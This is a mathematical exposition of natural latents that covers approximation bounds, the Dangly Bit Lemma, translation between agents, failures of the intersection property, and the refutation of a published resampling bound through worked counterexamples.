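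The same happens with small errors. Suppose all 1,000 variables are usually blank, and with probability 0.001 they contain such a string. Let M record whether they are blank. The mediation error is now 0.001 bits, but the conclusion still fails by 0.999 bits.

The sum of the redundancy errors is also necessary. If the observed variables are independent bits, M is constant, and N is again the whole string, then the mediation and blanket errors are zero. Each redundancy error equals the entropy of one of the bits, and the conclusion's error equals their sum.

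The theorem still survives approximation, since the constant is allowed to grow with the number of variables. But the bound is of little use for a system with thousands of separately modelled parts unless the errors are tiny.

### The Dangly Bit Lemma

The deterministic version requires each observed variable on its own to nearly determine the redundant latent. The post *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced this version in July 2024. Its proof is much shorter and depends on the Dangly Bit Lemma, the earlier rule for attaching an extra copy of a variable to a diagram.

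If one attaches a copy of Y to a diagram D, with X as its only parent, then:

error of the new diagram ≤ error of D + H(Y|X)

For the proof, let Z be all the other variables in D, and let Q(X,Z) be the product of P's conditionals along D. The new diagram's product is Q(X,Z) · P(Y|X). The chain rule for KL divergence splits the new error in two:

D( P(X,Z) ‖ Q(X,Z) ) + E[ D( P(Y|X,Z) ‖ P(Y|X) ) ]

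The first term is the error of D. The second is I(Y;Z|X), which equals H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z) and so cannot exceed H(Y|X).

The lemma also holds when Z already contains a copy of Y. In that case H(Y|X,Z) is zero, so the increase is exactly H(Y|X).

The lemma therefore replaces both stitching and the blanket condition. If X nearly determines N, then N and M share almost no information given X, so the proof doesn't need a separate premise about the two latents.

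In the earlier example with N = X1 XOR M, the problem appears only in the blanket condition if redundancy is stochastic. If redundancy is deterministic, it already appears in the redundancy errors, because H(N|X1) and H(N|X2) are both one bit.

### The deterministic version

Following the notation of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant latent. With two observed variables, the proof has four steps:

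1. Start from the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2, with error ε_med.
2. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X1. The error grows by at most H(Λ′|X1).
3. Attach another copy of Λ′ to X2. The error grows by H(Λ′|X2). The diagram is now Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′.
4. Sum out X1 and X2. Marginalization does not increase the error, and it leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′.

The final diagram requires Λ to determine Λ′, and its error is H(Λ′|Λ). Hence:

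H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

If ε_red is an upper limit on both redundancy errors, this becomes ε_med + 2ε_red, the form in the paper.

One can check the result without diagrams. Learning X1 as well as Λ leaves at most H(Λ′|X1) bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1)

Adding X2 to Λ′ can only increase the information shared with X1. The chain rule then gives

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′|X2)

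Substituting the second line into the first gives the same bound.

None of the coefficients in the bound can be reduced. For the redundancy terms, let X1 and X2 be independent bits, Λ a constant and Λ′ the pair (X1,X2). Then ε_med is zero, H(Λ′|X1) is the entropy of X2, and H(Λ′|X2) is the entropy of X1. Because Λ is constant, H(Λ′|Λ) is the sum of the two entropies, which equals the bound however small the entropies are. For the mediation term, let X1, X2 and Λ′ be copies of one bit, with Λ again constant. Both redundancy errors are then zero, and H(Λ′|Λ) equals ε_med.

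### Carol's coin

The 2025 paper applies the theorem to Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, X1 and X2. The mediator Λ is the bias, and the redundant latent Λ′ is the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ′|X1) is also zero, which leaves H(Λ′|X2) as the only remaining error term.

To calculate it, let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads in the first and second batches. Under Carol's uniform prior, N2 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. Each value of N2 determines a distribution for N1, and therefore the probability that the first median is heads. Wentworth and Lorell compute the entropy of the first median for each N2 and average the results, which gives 0.058 bits.

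The uncertainty about the first median varies widely around its average. It is almost a full bit if the second batch has exactly 500 heads, about 0.4 bits at 530 heads, and practically zero at 600. Overall, the two batches have different medians less than 2% of the time.

The paper sets ε_red to 0.058 bits, the larger of the two redundancy errors. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to improve this to 0.058 by tracking the two redundancy errors separately. With the separate terms kept in the bound, the answer is immediate:

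H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058

By a normal approximation to the number of heads, the true value is about 0.041 bits, smaller than 0.058 by a factor of about √2. Someone who knows the exact bias is uncertain only about the random variation in the first batch, while someone who has seen only the second batch is also uncertain about the bias, by a similar amount. All these figures are roughly proportional to one over the square root of the batch length, so batches of 4,000 flips would halve them.

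The stochastic version gives the same numbers. In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell applied it to the same coin with the bound 2(ε_med + ε_red + ε_blanket). The blanket error is zero because the flips determine the median, so the bound is again 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors separately again reduces it to 0.058 bits, because I(Λ′;X2|X1) is zero and I(Λ′;X1|X2) is 0.058.

### Many observed variables, or two batches

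Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping 1,000 die rolls into two batches of 500. This is useful for the stochastic version because its bound includes the mediation and blanket errors n times, which is only twice with two batches.

Suppose the thrower's habits cause a mediation error of 0.01 bits across 1,000 rolls. If each roll is a separate variable, the mediation term in the stochastic bound is n·ε_med, or 10 bits. Grouping the rolls into two batches reduces n to 2, so the term is at most 0.02 bits.

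Grouping the rolls into two batches slightly worsens the redundancy term. With the earlier estimates for the die's bias, the redundancy errors add up to about 3.6 bits over 1,000 single rolls and about 5 bits over two batches. The total still falls from 13.6 bits to about 5, entirely because the mediation term shrinks.

Grouping can also expose a latent that is redundant only in a weak sense. In the even-sum example with 1,000 bits, N is the whole string, and leaving out one bit loses no information. If the string is split into halves, leaving out one half loses 499 bits of information. The redundancy errors now include the large error that the factor n had allowed for.

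The deterministic bound does not contain n. Its proof uses only two observed variables, so with more than two, one can pick the two that best determine Λ′ and sum out the rest. The mediation error for this pair is at most the mediation error for all the observed variables. According to a comment reply on the 2023 post, smaller errors are the main mathematical benefit of requiring the latent to be recoverable from any single observed variable.

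But that requirement is hard to meet when the variables are small. Under Carol's prior, one flip that lands heads makes it about 75% likely that the median is heads, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. With single flips as the observed variables, the deterministic bound is 1.62 bits, although the median contains only one bit. With batches of 1,000, the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The deterministic bound has no factor of n for grouping to reduce, so grouping helps by making redundancy achievable instead.

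### Translation between two agents

In the translation theorem, Alice and Bob have latents Λ_A and Λ_B, which must both mediate between X1 and X2. The theorem states that Alice can be sure Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever mediator Bob has chosen, if and only if Λ_A is natural.

One direction follows from the deterministic theorem, with Bob's latent as the mediator and Alice's as the redundant latent:

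H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ Bob's mediation error + H(Λ_A|X1) + H(Λ_A|X2)

The bound does not include Alice's mediation error. For example, Carol's median is a poor mediator, but any exact mediator between the two batches determines it to within 0.058 bits. Alice's mediation error matters for translation in the other direction, where her latent is the mediator and must determine Bob's if Bob's is redundant. Two natural latents therefore determine each other, up to small errors.

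For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell observe that Bob could use X1 as his latent. X1 is always an exact mediator, because once it is known it is constant, and therefore independent of X2. If Alice's guarantee covers every mediator, then X1 must determine Λ_A, and by the same argument so must X2. These are the two redundancy conditions, and Alice's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

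The converse survives approximation with no loss. Suppose every exact mediator determines Alice's latent to within δ bits. X1 and X2 are themselves exact mediators, so both redundancy errors are at most δ. In the forward direction, if both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, every exact mediator determines her latent to within 2ε_red bits. The smallest δ that holds for every exact mediator is therefore between one and two times the larger redundancy error.

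The guarantee can be exact only in special systems. If X1 and X2 both determine Λ_A exactly, some function of X1 always equals some function of X2. An exact guarantee also requires X1 and X2 to be independent given this common value. In practice the guarantee is usually approximate. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, two distant regions give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and their detailed states are nearly independent given the temperature.

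The stochastic version of the translation theorem, in the March 2025 draft, guarantees less. It shows only that Λ_A → Λ_B → X, so Bob's latent contains everything that Alice's reveals about the observed variables X. Using only his own latent, Bob could sample a substitute for Alice's with the right joint distribution with X, but he could not necessarily work out the actual value of hers. If Alice attaches an unrelated coin toss to a natural latent, the combination is still natural in the stochastic sense, and Bob cannot know how the coin landed.

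The stochastic guarantee also requires the blanket condition, which Alice can satisfy by redrawing her latent given X. The converse works as before, with X₋ᵢ as Bob's latent, which is an exact mediator because only Xᵢ remains uncertain once X₋ᵢ is known. The guarantee's error is then I(Λ_A;X|X₋ᵢ), which equals I(Λ_A;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ), the stochastic redundancy error for Xᵢ.

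## Intersection-like steps, which have no error bound

With two observed variables, stochastic redundancy requires that X1 add no information about the latent Λ once X2 is known, and that X2 add none once X1 is known. The intersection property is the inference from these two conditions that neither variable reveals anything about Λ. It is valid at zero error for many distributions, but under approximation the conditions can hold almost exactly while the conclusion is completely false.

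### The premises are the redundancy conditions

In general terms, the intersection property is the following inference about three variables or groups of variables:

if A is independent of B given C, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together.

With A = Λ, B = X1 and C = X2, the premises are I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0 and I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0, which are the two stochastic redundancy conditions. The conclusion is I(Λ;X1,X2) = 0, so the latent carries no information about the observed variables.

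If X1, X2 and Λ are copies of one fair bit, both premises of the intersection property hold, but its conclusion fails by one bit. Every exact natural latent that carries information is also a counterexample.

The property does hold if every pair of values (x1, x2) has a positive probability, which is what full support means for the observed variables. The premises then give, for every pair,

P(λ|x1) = P(λ|x1,x2) = P(λ|x2)

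The left side does not depend on x2 and the right side does not depend on x1. Since the two sides are equal for all pairs, neither depends on x1 or x2, so Λ is independent of both variables. A system with full support therefore has no non-trivial exact natural latent. Carol's coin has full support because any sequence of 1,000 flips can follow any other.

In diagram terms, the step replaces two parent sets with their overlap. For the two redundancy diagrams, this leaves Λ with no parents, which the Frankenstein rule does not allow. If both parent sets also contained a variable D, the step would leave D as Λ's only parent.

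### Nearly true premises, false conclusion

Let X1 be a fair bit, let X2 be X1 flipped with probability δ, and let Λ = X1. All four pairs of observed values are possible, so the exact property applies. X2 adds nothing about Λ once we know X1, so one premise has zero error. The other has error H(X1|X2) = h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. But Λ and the observed variables have one bit of mutual information.

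| δ | Sum of input errors (bits) | Output error (bits) | Output divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | 1 | 88 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00147 | 1 | 679 |

This is worse than Kenig and Suciu's four-variable rule, whose output error shrinks with the input errors. Here the output error stays at one bit even as the input errors go to zero, so no function that goes to zero with the input errors, such as a square root, can bound it.

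The rule still fails when the three variables together have full support. They lack it when Λ always equals X1, but flipping Λ with probability δ as well, independently of X2, provides it. At δ = 0.001, the premises' errors then add up to 0.0094 bits, and the conclusion's error is 0.989 bits, about 105 times as large.

Kenig proves that for any constant, some distribution with full support over all three variables violates the bound. In Kenig's construction, the violation comes from three bits that nearly always agree. The strings 000 and 111 each have probability ½ − 3y, and the other six strings have probability y each. At y = 0.001, each premise has an error of about 0.013 bits, while each bit has 0.975 bits of mutual information with the other two jointly.

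Kenig discusses Markov networks, which are graphs whose links have no direction. An algorithm that learns such a graph typically omits the link between two variables if they are independent given all the others. People then read further independences off the graph, which relies on the intersection property. Suppose the algorithm treats anything under 0.1 bits as independence. In the example with δ = 0.01 and Λ = X1, every pair of variables then counts as independent given the third, so the graph has no links and represents three near-copies of one bit as mutually independent. Independences read off a directed diagram, by contrast, hold to within the diagram's error.

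The missing bound is also good for natural latents. If the intersection property had a constant λ, a latent could carry at most λ times its redundancy errors in information about the observed variables, so a latent with tiny errors would be nearly useless. Carol's median shares about one bit with the flips and has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.058 bits, so the ratio of information to error is about 17. Batches of 4,000 flips would raise it to about 34.

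### Extra premises that restore a bound

The chain rule does limit how much a redundant latent can contain:

I(Λ;X1,X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

This bound follows because the left side equals I(Λ;X1) + I(Λ;X2|X1), and I(Λ;X1) is at most I(Λ,X2;X1), which equals I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2). So if X1 and X2 are nearly independent, the intersection property survives with a constant of 1. The example with Λ = X1 reaches the bound exactly, because I(X1;X2) is 1 − h(δ) and the premises contribute the remaining h(δ).

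A stronger form of full support also works. Suppose every pair (x1, x2) has probability at least p. Then:

I(Λ;X1,X2) ≤ [ I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ] / p

The proof temporarily makes all k pairs equally likely, while keeping Λ's distribution for each pair.

1. Each pair's probability grows by a factor of at most 1/(kp). Each premise's error is an average over pairs, so it also grows by at most that factor.
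2. X1 and X2 are now independent. By the previous bound, the information that Λ shares with them is at most the sum of the new errors.
3. Restoring the original probabilities raises no pair's probability by more than a factor of k, so the information grows by at most a factor of k. The two factors multiply to 1/p.

Having this bound does not count as surviving approximation, because 1/p depends on the distribution. The bound is also useless for most systems with natural latents. In Carol's model, for example, the least likely pair of batches has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

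### Which implications carry over, and by how much

The intersection property is one entry in a wider classification of implications, which Kenig and Suciu began and Kenig extended. They sort implications by the kind of premise and study what constant each kind needs. One important kind of premise is a saturated independence, which involves every variable in the system. A functional dependency, which can be a premise or a conclusion, is a statement that some variables determine another.

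| Premises | Conclusion | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated independences and functional dependencies | A functional dependency | 1 |
| Saturated independences and functional dependencies | Two groups are independent given a third | Size of the smaller group |
| Unconditional independences | Two groups are independent given a third | Size of the smaller group |
| Any independences, where Shannon's inequalities prove the implication | Any independence | At most (2ⁿ)! |
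| Any independences, where the proof needs other inequalities | Any independence | Sometimes none |
| Premises that imply the conclusion only through the intersection property | Any independence | None |

The second and third rows improve on earlier results, in which the constant was the product of the two groups' sizes. For two groups of five dice, the constant falls from 25 to 5. The huge upper limit in the fourth row may be far larger than necessary. Kenig and Suciu show only that some implications need a constant of at least 3.

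The first two rows cover natural latents over two observed variables. The only variables are Λ, X1 and X2, so the mediation and stochastic redundancy conditions are all saturated independences, and deterministic redundancy is a pair of functional dependencies. With three variables, at least one of any two disjoint groups contains a single variable. So every independence or functional dependency that follows from these conditions in all distributions follows with a constant of 1.

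Kenig and Suciu also give a simple test for whether an implication of this type is valid. It holds for all distributions if it holds for those with two outcomes, each with probability ½. In such a distribution, each variable either keeps the same value in both outcomes or changes. I(A;B|C) is one bit if C stays fixed while A and B both change, and zero otherwise. With three variables there are only seven cases, few enough to check by hand.

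The intersection property fails in the case where all three variables change. Each premise conditions on a variable that reveals the outcome, so each premise has zero error, but the conclusion has an error of one bit. Mediation also holds in this case, so adding it as a third premise doesn't help.

For implications in the fifth row, Kenig and Suciu prove a weaker guarantee. For every ε > 0 there is a constant λ such that

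output error ≤ λ · (sum of input errors) + ε · (joint entropy of all variables)

A smaller ε requires a larger λ. Suciu (2024) explains in *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* that one can therefore recover the exact implication by letting the extra term go to zero in inequalities that hold without any premises.

The four-variable rule shows how this works. Its guarantee comes from an inequality that Matúš proved in 2007, which holds for every whole number k ≥ 1. In the example distribution from the first section, three premises have zero error, and the inequality reduces to

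I(C;D) ≤ (k−1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C)

At the table's smallest setting, ε = 0.001, I(B;C|D) is 2.9 millionths of a bit and I(B;D|C) is just under one bit. Choosing k near 830 balances the two terms and gives a bound of 0.0024 bits, compared with a true value of 0.0010. The best k depends on the input error, and substituting it into the bound produces the square root seen in the earlier table.

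Even this weaker guarantee fails for the intersection property. Kenig and Suciu's theorem requires the implication to hold for all distributions, and also for limits of their entropies. Distributions with full support can come arbitrarily close to three identical bits, for which the implication is false. In the example with Λ = X1, the joint entropy is 1 + h(δ), so with ε = ½ the inequality would require

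1 ≤ λ · h(δ) + ½ · (1 + h(δ))

For any λ, this is false once δ is small enough.

### The shared function in the exact case

Without full support, the two premises still have a useful consequence. The classical double Markov lemma, which Hayashi and Zhao (2026) generalize to quantum systems in *Sufficient Algebras for Conditional Double Markovity*, replaces the false conclusion with a true one. If both premises hold exactly, there is a label J such that:

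- X1 alone determines J, and so does X2;
- Λ is independent of X1 and X2 together, given J.

So whatever Λ reveals about the observed variables, it reveals through a function that they share.

The proof takes J to be the conditional distribution of Λ given X1. By the earlier chain of equalities, this equals the conditional distribution given X2 for every pair of values that can occur, so X2 also determines J. Once we know J, learning X1 and X2 does not change the distribution of Λ.

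If the premises also condition on another variable D, the label may depend on D, and Λ is independent of the rest given D and J. In the correct version of the diagram step, Λ's parents are therefore the variables in both parent sets, plus a shared label.

One can find all possible shared labels from a graph with the values of X1 on one side, the values of X2 on the other, and a link between any two values that can occur together. Each connected part of the graph is a block, and either observable determines which block the system is in. Any function that both observables determine has the same value at both ends of every link, so it is constant within each block.

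Suppose X1 and X2 each take values from 1 to 4. Their values always fall in the same block, either {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and all eight allowed pairs are equally likely. Let Λ be the block's label, reported wrongly 10% of the time. Λ satisfies both redundancy conditions exactly, but it is not a mediator, because X1 and X2 each reveal the true block and Λ leaves it uncertain. Each observed variable determines J, which here is the true label, but even together they do not determine Λ.

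Full support links every value of X1 to every value of X2, so there is only one block and J is constant, which recovers the intersection property. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) gives the more general condition that the graph be connected. For example, suppose X1 can be 1, 2 or 3, and X2 can be either X1 or X1 + 1. Some pairs are impossible, such as X1 = 1 and X2 = 4, but the intersection property still holds because a chain of links connects all the values.

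If Λ also satisfies mediation, then J does too:

I(X1;X2|J) = I(X1;X2|J,Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

The equality holds because Λ is independent of the observables given J, and the inequality holds because X1 determines J. So whenever an exact stochastic natural latent exists, J is an exact deterministic one. Given any value of J, X1 and X2 are independent, and every combination of their remaining possible values can occur.

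### Why approximation breaks the block argument

The blocks depend on which pairs are possible, however improbable those pairs are. In the example with four values, suppose X2 comes from the wrong block with probability one in a million. The graph is then connected, so there is only one block and the label is constant, even though X1 still leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about X2's original block.

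Defining J as the conditional distribution of Λ causes a different problem. Let Λ be the bias of Carol's coin. Each redundancy error is about half a bit, by the same calculation that gave 2.5 bits for the die. But the distribution of the bias given the first batch differs slightly for every possible number of heads, so J determines that number exactly. By a normal approximation, someone who sees only the second batch still has about 6 bits of uncertainty about the number of heads in the first. J is therefore far from being a shared function, even though the two batches lead to similar beliefs about the bias.

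Merging values of J whose distributions are nearly equal does not solve this by itself. Any two adjacent head counts, such as 500 and 501, have nearly equal distributions, so merging every such pair leaves a single value. Keeping more than one value requires boundaries, such as the one Carol's median draws at 500, and each boundary adds uncertainty for batches close to it.

An approximate version therefore has to show that some choice of boundaries works for every distribution. Hayashi and Zhao note that their results concern exact preservation of a state, and that an approximate version would have to control how the shared structure changes. For natural latents, an approximate substitute now has a computer-checked proof, but it does not follow from the exact argument.

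*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* asks whether, for individual strings, the premises' errors plus some suitable measure of what y and z have in common can bound the information that x shares with them. It measures information by program length instead of probability, and it leaves the general case open. For random variables, the entropy of the block label is too strict a measure. In the example with Λ = X1, for every δ > 0 there is only one block, so the label's entropy is zero, yet Λ shares one bit with the observables.

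### Telling the two kinds of step apart

The proofs of the rules for re-rooting, adding arrows, marginalization, Frankenstein diagrams and stitching all split conditional mutual informations by the chain rule and drop nonnegative terms. The proofs of the Dangly Bit Lemma and of both versions of the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent do the same. None of these proofs depends on which outcomes are possible.

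The proofs of the intersection property, the double Markov lemma and the exact step from a stochastic natural latent to a deterministic one all use equalities between two conditional distributions, which hold wherever an outcome has positive probability. They then chain these equalities together across a block. Small errors in the equalities can add up along the chain, and links of tiny probability count as much as any others.

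Quantum systems provide further evidence that the chain rule is not enough for this second class. Quantum conditional mutual information also obeys the chain rule and is never negative, but Hayashi and Zhao construct a state of four quantum bits, A, B, C and D, that satisfies both premises given D and has no suitable label. For any system J added without disturbing the original state, A still shares one bit with B and C given D and J.

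A step in the second class can fail under approximation in two ways. The conclusion of the intersection property becomes false, whereas the proof of the double Markov lemma stops working, which leaves open whether a different proof could establish an approximate conclusion.

### Could one list all the valid rules?

Kosoy asked about classifying the rules and, in the discussion that followed, split the question into two parts. One part is how hard it is, for ordinary probability distributions, to determine whether a diagram follows from a given set of diagrams. Kosoy suggested that this problem would probably be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, if a set of basic moves generated all valid inferences and the number of moves needed had a reasonable limit.

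Studený's theorem rules out a finite list of axioms for deriving every implication between conditional independences, and the information theorist Cheuk Ting Li proved in 2022 that no algorithm can decide them all. Since a diagram can express any single conditional independence, the same limit applies to diagrams. Restricted classes, such as a single starting diagram or saturated premises, remain manageable.

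Kosoy also asked whether the rules can be derived in category theory, which studies how processes compose without specifying what they are made of. A Markov category is an abstract setting for random processes, and its string diagrams show them as boxes joined by wires. Kosoy pointed out that fewer rules might hold in a Markov category, because some may depend on facts about probability that it does not include.

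A reader who had spent a summer on this approach at MATS, a research training programme, replied that a full classification probably does not exist but most of the rules make sense in categorical terms. Factorization transfer is nearly trivial in those terms, and the joint independence rule is a short lemma. The Frankenstein and stitching rules are less tidy because they involve arbitrary choices about which diagram supplies a variable's parents. The reader suspected that both are colimits, a general way of gluing objects together along shared parts, but had not worked out the details. The reader also expected that one would have to add some rules, including Frankenstein, as explicit assumptions so that the diagrams behave like real distributions.

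## Resampling a latent: a rule published with a bound and then refuted

Resampling replaces a latent with a fresh draw from its conditional distribution given some of the observed variables. Let Λ be the bias of Carol's coin. Someone who has seen only the second batch of flips, X2, can work out how probable each bias is and draw a new bias, Λ′, from that distribution. Λ′ depends on the flips only through X2, so one redundancy diagram, X1 → X2 → Λ′, holds exactly. The other, X2 → X1 → Λ′, may hold only approximately.

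If both of Λ's own redundancy errors are zero, this error is zero too. P(Λ|X1,X2) then equals P(Λ|X2), so Λ′ has the same joint distribution with the observed variables as Λ. But this argument relies on conditional distributions being equal, as the proof of the intersection property does, and gives no bound when they are only approximately equal.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) claimed that if both of Λ's redundancy errors are at most ε, and every combination of values of X1, X2 and Λ has positive probability, then the error of X2 → X1 → Λ′ is at most 9ε. For Carol's coin, the error rises only from about 0.5 bits to about 0.8, by a large-sample approximation. But for other distributions it can grow by any factor, which refutes the bound. The theorem in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had relied on that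 bound.

### The published proof

The proof has three steps.

1. **Scale the errors down.** Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise a constant that Λ never takes. Γ reveals Λ a fraction p of the time and nothing the rest of the time, so every error in the theorem shrinks by exactly the factor p. If some distribution broke the bound, others with arbitrarily small errors would break it too, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
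2. **Replace KL divergence with a distance.** When two distributions P and Q are close, a second-order expansion gives D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², with D in natural units. The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is ordinary Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. **Use the triangle inequality.** P(Λ|X2) is close to P(Λ|X1,X2), which is close to P(Λ|X1), which in turn is close to P(Λ′|X1). Each of these three distances is at most √(ε/2) on average, the last one because averaging over X2 cannot increase the distance. The total is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring it and multiplying by 2 gives 9ε.

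Jeremy Gillen commented under the post that the first step felt like magic, which made him suspicious of it. The scaling is correct, but step 2 cannot use its result. The expansion requires the ratio Q/P to be close to 1 at every outcome that matters. Scaling multiplies P and Q by the same factor wherever Γ reveals Λ, so it brings their difference close to zero but leaves their ratio unchanged.

Suppose an event has probability z under P and z/100 under Q. For small z, the KL divergence is about 3.6z nats, while the expansion gives 1.6z. Making z smaller doesn't reduce the relative error, because both numbers shrink in proportion. If the event is a million times less likely under Q than under P, the figures are 12.8z and 2.0z, and the discrepancy grows without limit as the event becomes even less likely under Q.

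Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw in October 2025. They had set out to practice natural-latent proofs and perhaps improve the constant. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) report working through the argument for about 20 hours before noticing the problem, then spending several days verifying it. Their numerical counterexamples looked at first like rounding errors, but higher-precision arithmetic showed that they were real. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier found similar counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and dismissed them as rounding errors.

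### A counterexample with three outcomes

Let X1 and X2 be bits with the following joint distribution, and let Λ = X1:

- (0,0) has probability 1 − 2c
- (0,1) has probability c
- (1,1) has probability c

X1 determines Λ, so I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0. Mediation is also exact, because X1 is constant once Λ is known. The only error is I(Λ;X1|X2), which equals H(X1|X2). If X2 = 0, X1 must be 0. If X2 = 1, which happens with probability 2c, X1 is a fair bit. The error is therefore 2c bits.

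Now draw Λ′ from P(Λ|X2). When X2 = 0, Λ′ is 0, and when X2 = 1, Λ′ is a fresh fair bit. The new redundancy error is

I(Λ′;X2|X1) = H(Λ′|X1) − H(Λ′|X2)

The second entropy is again 2c. For the first, consider the two values of X1:

- X1 = 1 has probability c and implies X2 = 1, so Λ′ is a fair bit. This contributes c bits.
- X1 = 0 has probability 1 − c and leaves a probability of c/(2(1−c)) that Λ′ is 1. This contributes (1−c) · h(c/(2(1−c))) bits, where h is the entropy of a coin with that bias.

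Subtracting 2c gives

new error = (1−c) · h( c/(2(1−c)) ) − c

For small c, the new error divided by the old one is about ¼ log₂(1/c) + 0.11.

| c | Original error (bits) | Error after resampling (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 1.8 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.0020 | 0.0051 | 2.6 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻²⁹ | 25.1 |

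The ratio exceeds 9 once c is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and it grows without limit as c shrinks. The theorem assumes full support, which the example lacks because five combinations of X1, X2 and Λ never occur. Giving each of them a probability far smaller than c fixes this and changes the errors negligibly.

The slow growth helps explain why numerical searches had been reassuring. Wentworth and Lorell had searched for the worst case by optimization and found a new error of at most about four times the sum of the two original ones. That would allow a new error of 8ε if both original errors could equal ε, but in the worst cases one was five to ten times the other, so they expected the constant could be lowered from 9 to about 4. In the three-outcome example, the ratio does not reach four until c is near one in 50,000. Wentworth and Lorell also found that the factor seemed to drop to about 1 if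 the sum included the mediation error, but in this example that error is zero, so including it does not change the sum.

Gillen and Harwood's first posted counterexample had a ratio just above 10, measured against the larger of the two redundancy errors. Lorell then found that, in a family of distributions with the same structure, the ratio rises without limit as one parameter increases. One setting tried had probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. The three-outcome example is simpler and needs less extreme numbers, but the bound fails there for a similar reason: one outcome is much less likely before resampling than after it.

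### Where the extra error comes from

Three distributions over X1, X2 and the latent make the cause visible. In each formula, X stands for both observed variables:

- S = P(X) · P(Λ|X2), the distribution after resampling
- Q = P(X) · P(Λ|X1), the product for the other redundancy diagram
- R = P(X) · S(Λ|X1), the product for that same diagram when one starts from S instead of P

The original errors are D(P‖S) and D(P‖Q). The error after resampling is D(S‖R).

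All the rules with a finite constant in the earlier sections keep P fixed, extend it by a new variable, or sum a variable out. Their output error is an average of logarithms over the same distribution as their input errors. Resampling changes that distribution. A small D(P‖S) guarantees that S gives enough probability to whatever is likely under P. It provides much less control over outcomes that are likely under S but rare or impossible under P, because an average over P gives them little or no weight.

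In the example, the outcome X1 = 0, X2 = 1, Λ = 1 is impossible under P. Under S it has probability c/2, because the fresh draw can be 1 when X1 is 0. Under the product R it has probability about c²/2. At c = 2⁻²⁰ the log of the ratio of these two probabilities is 20 bits, so this outcome contributes (c/2) · 20 = 10c bits, nearly all of the new error.

A weaker guarantee, perhaps with an extra logarithm, also fails if the variables can take many values, even though the error in the table still goes to zero. Suppose X2 is usually blank, but with probability 2% it contains a random string of 200 bits. When it does, X1 copies the string half the time and is blank otherwise. When X2 is blank, so is X1. Let Λ = X1 again. The original errors are still 0 and 0.02 bits, since the only uncertainty is whether X1 copied the string.

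After resampling, Λ′ also copies the string half the time, but independently of whether X1 did. With probability 0.5%, X1 is blank while Λ′ and X2 contain the same 200-bit string. The surprise of that match adds 0.005 × 200 = 1 bit to the 0.035 bits in the first row of the table, so the new error is 1.035 bits.

In general, let X2 contain a string of 2/c bits with probability 2c. The original errors add up to 2c, and the error after resampling is always more than one bit. So no function of the input errors that goes to zero with them can bound the output error, which is also true of the intersection property.

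Drawing the new latent from P(Λ|X1) would do no harm in these examples, because X1 determines Λ. But in other examples, resampling fails in both directions. One such example combines two independent copies of the three-outcome example, with the roles of the observed variables swapped in the second copy and a latent that consists of both copies' latents. Mediation is still exact and each redundancy error is 2c, but resampling in either direction increases one of these errors by an unbounded factor.

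### Chaining the diagrams without leaving P

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell asked a different question. Instead of measuring the new latent's error from S, one can ask how far P is from R, the distribution that results from imposing one redundancy diagram and then the other. With some help from a language model, they proved what they call chainability:

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖S) + D(P‖Q)

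The proof uses only the chain rule for KL divergence and the fact that summing out a variable cannot increase it.

1. Split the logarithm of P/R into the logarithm of P/Q and that of Q/R. Averaged over P, the first gives D(P‖Q).
2. Q and R share the factor P(X), so Q/R = P(Λ|X1)/S(Λ|X1). This ratio depends only on X1 and Λ. P and S also have the same distribution of X1, so the average of the second logarithm is the divergence between the marginals P(X1,Λ) and S(X1,Λ).
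3. These marginals come from P and S by summing out X2. Their divergence is therefore at most D(P‖S).

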